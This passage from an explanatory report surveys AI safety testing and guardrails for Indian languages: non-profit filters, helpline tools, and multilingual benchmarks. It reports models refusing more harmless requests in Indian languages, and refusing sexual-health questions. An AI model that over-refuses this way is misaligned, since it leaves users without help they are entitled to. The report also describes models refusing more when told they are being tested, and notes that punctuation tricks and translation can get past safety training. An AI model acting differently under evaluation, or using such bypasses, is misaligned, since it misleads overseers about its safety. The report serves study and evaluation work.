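Some non-profits want fewer restrictions than models already have. At another panel at the summit, on 20 February 2026, Prabhakar described a group that supports people affected by HIV, including adolescents. It wanted young users to be able to talk to its service about sexual health. According to Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026), an automatic transcript of the panel, she explained that many models treat such a conversation as unsafe. The group thought that a chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would be no better than the parents and the society that already avoid it.

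Prabhakar said this was the first time Tattle had heard an organisation say it did not want the default safeguards. But other non-profits working with adolescents were clear that their services should not discuss sex at all. Both positions are reasonable for the organisations that hold them, so no single default can suit both.

A filter is little help to the HIV group because it can only remove content. If the underlying model avoids talking about sex, the group has to give it different instructions or use a different model, then make sure that its own filter doesn't block the same questions. Llama Guard's category for sexual content covers only erotica, so questions about infection or contraception ought to pass. Its category for "specialized advice" is more of a problem because it includes medical advice, which a health service has to give. Tattle's documentation describes no setting for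 switching off a category, and a non-profit can use the custom list to flag more messages but not to exempt any.

### From the API to Kaapi

Tech4Dev has a more flexible system in Kaapi, its platform for connecting non-profits' software to AI models. Each non-profit chooses which checks to apply to users' messages and which to the model's responses. Project Tech4Dev's *How Kaapi Works* lists options including a slur filter, a list of banned words, a detector for personal data such as Aadhaar numbers (India's national identity numbers), and a classifier for toxic content. Other checks test whether a question is within the service's subject and whether the response answers it, which is closer to what the non-profits had asked for. When a check finds a problem, Kaapi can delete the offending text, ask the user to rephrase, or stop the request.

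Kaapi very probably uses Tattle's work. In February 2026, Tattle reported that it had presented "Kaapi Guardrails" at a Tech4Dev meeting and described them as guardrails it had developed. Tech4Dev also held an online event about them, *Building Resposible AI for Social sector*, under both organisations' names. Tech4Dev doesn't credit Tattle in its guide to Kaapi, but Kaapi's code contains a slur check named after Uli.

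The slur filter in Kaapi covers only Hindi and English, so Tamil and Malayalam speakers lose even the word matching they had in Tattle's API. Non-profits can set how severe a word must be before the filter acts, using the severity ratings that activists gave the words in 2023. A women's helpline could therefore tolerate mild insults that a service for schoolchildren might block.

Kaapi has the same weakness as Tattle's API. If the guardrails service is unreachable, messages go through unchecked. Tech4Dev chose this so that a fault in the safety checks wouldn't take down the whole service. This is a fair argument for a chatbot that advises pregnant women, who may need an answer quickly. It is weaker for one that talks to children, and a non-profit should be able to choose whether its chatbot keeps running without the checks.

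It is unclear how many non-profits use any of these filters. At the summit panel on the Tech4Dev programme, Sreekanth described Tattle's slur list and the Llama Guard check and asked whether anyone had used them. The Digital Watch transcript gives the answer as "Not yet" but doesn't make clear who said it. Sreekanth then recalled that Simple Education had designed its own way of handling off-topic questions. The page for Project Tech4Dev's code, *kaapi-guardrails*, still describes it as a place for "experiments" and, like Tattle's documentation, gives no error rates.

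Non-profits can test a whole chatbot in Kaapi before they release it. They upload typical questions with the answers they want, and Kaapi compares the chatbot's answers with those. It uses a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, and LLM-as-judge, in which one language model grades another's responses.

Prabhakar warned the summit audience that such a judge has the same trouble with Indian languages as the model it is grading, and advised having people check a sample of the answers, even if only 0.5%. Mala Kumar of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, added that using the same model as chatbot and judge magnifies its biases. Checking a sample is sound advice, but if a small organisation runs a test of 500 questions, 0.5% is only two or three answers. That is enough to notice that the judge can't process Tamil, but far too few to measure how often it is wrong.

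She expected that people would still be needed to find new weaknesses too. Her example was the discovery that punctuation in Indian languages can make a model ignore its safety training. Once a person has discovered this, software can try one symbol after another, but developers will fix the weaknesses it finds, and a person will have to find the next kind.

### Work with the RATI Foundation

Tattle has also worked with the RATI Foundation, a Mumbai organisation that deals with violence against women and children and runs a helpline called Meri Trustline. In late 2025 the two organisations published *Make it Real*, a report on AI-generated images in cases that reached the helpline. About 10% of cases now involve images manipulated with AI, according to StopVAW's *India* (2025).

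Tattle announced that women were the victims in 92% of the cases involving AI, compared with 72% of all cases of digitally manipulated content. In most cases of AI-generated sexual content, the abuser had no previous connection with the victim and used AI because he had no access to her private pictures. These figures cover only people who contacted one helpline, and men may be less likely to call. That difference is less likely to explain the finding about strangers, which suggests that keeping intimate pictures private no longer gives much protection.

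The report also found that copyright complaints were often more effective than reports of gender-based abuse at getting platforms to remove images. StopVAW's summary of the report calls India's legal system "ill-equipped" to respond, but Tattle's announcement says existing law is adequate and the problem is getting police and courts to apply it.

In May 2026, Tattle described a tool it was developing with RATI for caseworkers who report such images. Caseworkers have to find out which of a platform's rules an image breaks, and the rules of the main platforms run to hundreds of pages. The tool gives a language model the published policies of Meta, Instagram, YouTube and X. The caseworker types a short description of the case, and the model lists the policies that apply, starting with the most serious, with the relevant clause and a reason for each. For an intimate picture of a 14-year-old on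 Instagram, it lists child sexual exploitation first, then the sharing of intimate images without consent, then bullying.

Tattle writes that this work used to take an experienced counsellor hours and a new one possibly days, and now takes minutes. The saving is plausible, since language models can search long documents quickly. But Tattle's post contains no test of how often the model picks the right policy or misses one, and the estimate doesn't include the time needed to correct mistakes. Tattle was still adjusting the severity ratings with RATI's staff and building a way to update the policies automatically. Until that works, the model may cite a rule that a platform has since changed. Caseworkers can check the clause it quotes, but new counsellors, who would gain most from the tool, are also the least likely to notice an error.

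Ranking policies by severity may also not be the best way to get a picture taken down, because *Make it Real* found that a copyright complaint often succeeds where a report of abuse fails. RATI's records of which complaints worked would be a better basis for the ranking, and could also be used to test the tool.

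## The argument against English-centred safety testing, and the evidence for it

In December 2025, Tattle published an essay by Aditi Aggarwal that makes a broader argument than Tattle's report to MLCommons. Aggarwal writes that most work on AI safety comes from the Global North, concentrates on English-language models and English-speaking users, and assumes that safety means the same thing in every language, culture and use. Aggarwal concludes that safety in the Global South requires lists of risks and safeguards based on the places where people will use AI.

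The essay is particularly critical of efforts to align AI with "human values", which Aggarwal thinks assume that users resemble the people who build the systems. More varied training data would not be enough, because a model keeps the biases it has already learned. Aggarwal ends by asking what each community regards as non-negotiable, such as privacy or agreement with cultural norms, and whether developers can adjust models from the Global North for places that had no part in their design.

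Aggarwal reports no measurements, and the conclusion rests almost entirely on the point about what safety means. Developers who test only in English could translate their existing tests, so communities need their own lists of risks only if the translated tests would miss some risks.

It is also unclear who would speak for a community. "Cultural norms" may be the norms of a majority, including the views on caste and marriage that Tattle's own experts wanted models to resist. When those experts wrote the Hindi prompts, they set aside Indian law on marital rape and recommended a United Nations convention. They used local knowledge to decide what to test for and an international standard to decide what was wrong. This approach seems better than the essay's, and it doesn't require giving up a shared definition of safety.

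The argument combines three claims that need different evidence:

- **A model may treat the same request less safely in another language.** Testing this takes the same prompts in several languages, including English.
- **Safety tests may leave out local harms.** People who know those harms have to write prompts about them, and somebody then has to check whether the prompts expose failures that other prompts miss.
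- **A response may pass a safety test and still not help the user.** Users, or people who know their circumstances, have to judge this.

### Which languages to test

Tattle had already worked for MLCommons on the more practical question of which Indian languages to include in future safety benchmarks. Vaidya and colleagues answered it in a January 2025 survey of published documents. They tested no models themselves, and the survey covers language ability, not safety.

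The survey found 28 models usable in Indian languages among more than 400, based mostly on their developers' descriptions. Only ten of the 28 were made specifically for Indian languages. The others learned the languages from general training data, which contains little of them. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, is mostly in English. The ten Indian languages in the survey's figures made up about 0.47% of it. Hindi, which has 528 million speakers in India, accounted for 0.2%.

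Vaidya and colleagues also found 14 papers that tested models in Indian languages. Most of the datasets were direct translations from English, so a model could do well on them and still fail at tasks that require knowledge of Indian society. The team used the results to sort 12 languages into three groups. Models did best in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu, less well in Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Assamese, and worst in Odia and Punjabi. Even in the top group, models did much worse than in English. The team proposed Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil for safety benchmarks because they are India's five most widely spoken languages and models handled them relatively well.

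Developers have since replaced the models in the survey, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the ranking is out of date. Choosing languages is still difficult. Odia has 37.5 million speakers in India, more than Malayalam's 34.8 million, but the models handled Odia worse. Testing only the languages that models handle well leaves out the speakers whom models may serve worst. Vaidya and colleagues pointed out that unsafe responses might do more harm in a language that models handle badly if many people use it, and they could not firmly recommend any language beyond the first five.

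If a model can barely write Odia, a safety test in Odia mostly measures its command of the language, and a judge model may be no better at reading the responses. This reason for leaving such languages out weakens as models improve, but several later Indian test sets still omit Odia.

### The same request in different languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a safety benchmark by two researchers at the software company Oracle, does include Odia. A team with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts in English about caste, religion, politics, health misinformation and other subjects. A quarter of the prompts are harmless. Native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, for a total of 6,000. Ten models responded to each prompt, and GPT-4o labelled every response "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" or "ambiguous".

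The main result is an agreement rate of 12.8%, which is how often a model's responses to all 12 translations of a prompt received the same label. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take it to mean that safety judgements differ in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. This makes the inconsistency sound worse than it is, because one different label out of twelve counts as disagreement. If each response had an independent 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time. The paper also gives each model a "consistency" score, between 58% and 85%, but no formula for it.

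Many of the disagreements are also harmless. If a model refuses a question in Hindi and gives an innocuous explanation in Tamil, the two labels differ, but neither user is harmed.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the method:

- **Translation.** Reviewers checked 720 of the translated prompts and replaced 28. At that rate, about 200 of the prompts that nobody checked would also need replacing.
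- **The judge.** On a sample of 3,000 responses, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. A judge that errs now and then will make a consistent model look inconsistent.
- **Length.** The researchers cut responses off at 200 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Indian scripts usually need more tokens than English for the same content. One of the paper's examples is a Kannada response that GPT-4o called ambiguous because it was incomplete. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had high rates of ambiguous responses, and the cut-off may be part of the reason.

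The biggest gap in the evidence for Tattle's argument is the lack of an English comparison. All 60,000 responses in the study are to the translations, and the paper's tables give no English rates. IndicSafe is good evidence that models behave unevenly across Indian languages, but it doesn't show that English speakers are safer. The rate of unsafe responses also varied widely by model. It was 1% for Grok-3 and less than 3% for Claude Sonnet 4, but nearly half for two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B.

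*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English as well as Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The table shows how often each model refused, with the five Indian languages averaged.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Indian languages | Harmless, English | Harmless, Indian languages |
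|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 83.1% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 68.4% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 69.4% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 79.1% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

Garg and colleagues compared how often each model refused harmful requests in each Indian language and in English, making 20 comparisons. The model refused significantly less often than in English in seven comparisons and more often in three, and there was no clear difference in the other ten. The worst case was Qwen2.5 in Tamil, which refused 60% of harmful requests, compared with 76% in English. Gemma refused more than 90% in Telugu and Kannada, but the Telugu figure is probably too high. A native speaker disagreed with 68 of the judge's 320 Telugu labels, and in all 68 the judge had recorded a refusal where the speaker thought the model had complied.

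Results were more consistent for harmless requests, which every model refused more often in every Indian language than in English. The judge counted any response without substantive help as a refusal, so some of these may have been poor responses rather than real refusals. In both cases, the user got no substantive help with an ordinary question.

Sarvam-M is relevant to Aggarwal's question about adjusting models from the Global North. The Indian company Sarvam made it by further training a model from the French company Mistral, and it refused harmful requests at rates that did not differ significantly between languages. One model is not enough to show that Sarvam's training was the cause, but the result suggests that developers can get similar refusal rates in English and Indian languages without training a model from scratch.

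These four models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The closest evidence on commercial models is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026), which covers 61 configurations of models from five closed families in ten languages. Twenty-two of the 61 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, the ones with little digital text. But low-resource languages still pose a danger. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in 78 such languages and found that translating requests the models had responded to safely in English produced unsafe responses in 22% to 44% of cases on average.

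Models are often safer in English, but not always, so a developer has to test each model in each language. None of this work gives separate results for the newest commercial models in Indian languages.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Garg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models behave differently when they are being tested. They put a short note before each request. In one version, they told the model that this was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe responses would count as failures. With this note, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 14.4 percentage points higher than with no note in the Indian languages, and 10.6 points higher in English.

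The note also reduced the measured difference between languages. Without it, Qwen3's refusal rate for harmful requests was 12.5 points lower in the Indian languages than in English. With it, the difference was about three points. A model that recognises a benchmark could therefore appear equally safe in Hindi and English when it is not.

This is a problem for both translated and locally written tests, but the study probably overstates its size, because few benchmarks make it so obvious that they are tests. Garg and colleagues also made a subtler comparison that gives a better idea of the size. They told the models that their responses were being logged, either to improve the product or for review by a safety team. Mentioning the safety team raised refusals by 4.6 points. The researchers didn't test whether models can recognise a safety test in Hindi from the prompts alone.

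### Harms that tests leave out

It is easier to show that tests omit local harms. MLCommons' rules, for instance, would probably let a model name the victim of a sex-related crime, which is illegal in India. Since Tattle's pilot, other groups have built tests around Indian systems. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) has prompts about Aadhaar identity numbers, the UPI payment system and digital lending. The Aadhaar prompts range from ordinary questions about enrolling, which a model should answer, to requests for help forging documents, which it should refuse. Including both is sensible, because otherwise a model could get full marks by refusing to discuss Aadhaar.

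It is harder to show that the omissions matter. A model that refuses to write phishing messages in general may also refuse to write one aimed at UPI users, even if no one has tested it on UPI. Koyejo found that models refuse different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism, which suggests that a general test can predict a good deal about how models handle local harms.

But a model can only refuse what it recognises as harmful. It may refuse to help forge an identity card from any country and still miss a coded caste insult, or repeat the false rumour about Ambedkar that one of Tattle's experts raised. Local prompts are most likely to be worth writing for harms of this kind. MLCommons' missing comparison of the two sets of Hindi prompts would have been a good test of this.

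Aggarwal's description of the field also fits India less well than it did. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) announced a benchmark that experts built in 12 languages, though it tests knowledge of Indian culture, not safety. In August 2026 AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the company Josh Talks launched a platform for testing AI in Indian conditions. It covers safety and cultural appropriateness, among other things, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

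### Safe responses that do not help

The best evidence on usefulness comes from Samiksha, a project by the data company Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India. It tests whether models answer everyday questions well, and doesn't try to provoke harmful responses. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues (*Samiksha*) first interviewed 14 civil society organisations working in health, law, finance and education, half of which had already launched chatbots. Paid workers then wrote questions in their own languages, drawing on their own lives, and language experts rejected any that sounded like a textbook. This produced 23,785 questions in Indian English and ten other Indian languages. Seventeen models answered them, and native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of answers from 14 of the models.

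Ordinary safety tests would miss some of the failures. When asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, a model recommended payment services that operate in Bangladesh. This is the same kind of failure as giving an Indian user a foreign helpline. It is more understandable here, since Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and nobody had told the model where the user was, but the model could have asked. In a more serious example, health experts warned that a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor urgently, because people who are afraid of a diagnosis may use them as a reason to wait. Each suggestion might be harmless by itself, so a judge looking for dangerous content would probably not object.

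Samiksha also shows how hard it is to automate these judgements. Bhat and colleagues had four language models grade the same answers, but their rankings agreed only weakly with the human ones (a Kendall's tau of 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The models ranked GPT-5 first, while people scoring one answer at a time ranked it last. The human results are less settled than this suggests, because GPT-5 came second when people compared two answers side by side. People may have found its answers long and full of jargon when they read each one on its own, but still preferred them to most of the alternatives.

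Samiksha is an impressive demonstration that community-written tests can scale, with almost twelve times as many prompts as Tattle's Hindi set. But reaching that scale meant giving up workers' judgements of factual accuracy. Workers in a pilot had found accuracy hard to judge, so Bhat and colleagues asked them whether they would trust the answer instead. As a result, a confident but mistaken answer about diabetes could score well. Experts reviewed only a small selection of answers, mainly in English.

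Tattle's kind of test would also be harder to scale up in this way. Most people can write a question about their health or savings, but far fewer know how perpetrators of caste violence talk, and writing prompts about it for weeks is distressing. Samiksha shows that large numbers of paid native speakers can write good everyday questions, which would suit tests of usefulness. Safety prompts would still need a smaller group of experts.

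### The case for translated tests

Translation has advantages that Tattle tends to leave out of its argument. It takes less work. IndicSafe turned 500 English prompts into 6,000, while Tattle needed six workshops to produce about 2,000 in one language. Translation also makes results comparable across languages. In Samiksha, the questions and the raters differ from language to language, so a lower score in Assamese might mean worse answers, harder questions or stricter raters. To find out whether a model is less safe in Tamil than in English, researchers have to ask it the same questions in both.

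Not every difference between languages should count as a fault. Business Today's *Anthropic study puts Hindi among Claude's warmest languages* (2026) describes research in which Claude's Hindi responses tended to emphasise warmth and care, while its English ones leaned towards accuracy and precision. A Hindi speaker asking about a family quarrel may want warmth, but it would be a problem if that warmth made an answer about medicine less accurate. Speakers of the same language also want different things from a chatbot, as the HIV group's request for fewer restrictions showed.

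The gap in quality may also be closing, at least in Hindi. Samiksha's raters gave Hindi answers an average of 2.65 out of 3, slightly above the 2.61 for Indian English. Even allowing for the differences in questions and raters, that is very different from Tattle's survey, where every Indian language was well behind English. These scores don't show that the gap in safety has closed too, or that Odia, which Samiksha leaves out, has caught up.

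A translated test can also be partly local. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote prompts about Indian harms in English and then translated them, which keeps the languages comparable. But because they started in English, they are likely to have missed insults and allusions that exist only in Hindi or Tamil.

Researchers could translate Tattle's Hindi prompts into English and give both versions to the same models. This would show whether a model fails because it can't recognise the harm or because its safeguards are weaker in Hindi. If it fails in both languages, its developer needs to train it on more information about India. If it fails only in Hindi, the developer needs to make the safety training work in Hindi too, and a test translated from English would probably have been enough to find the problem.
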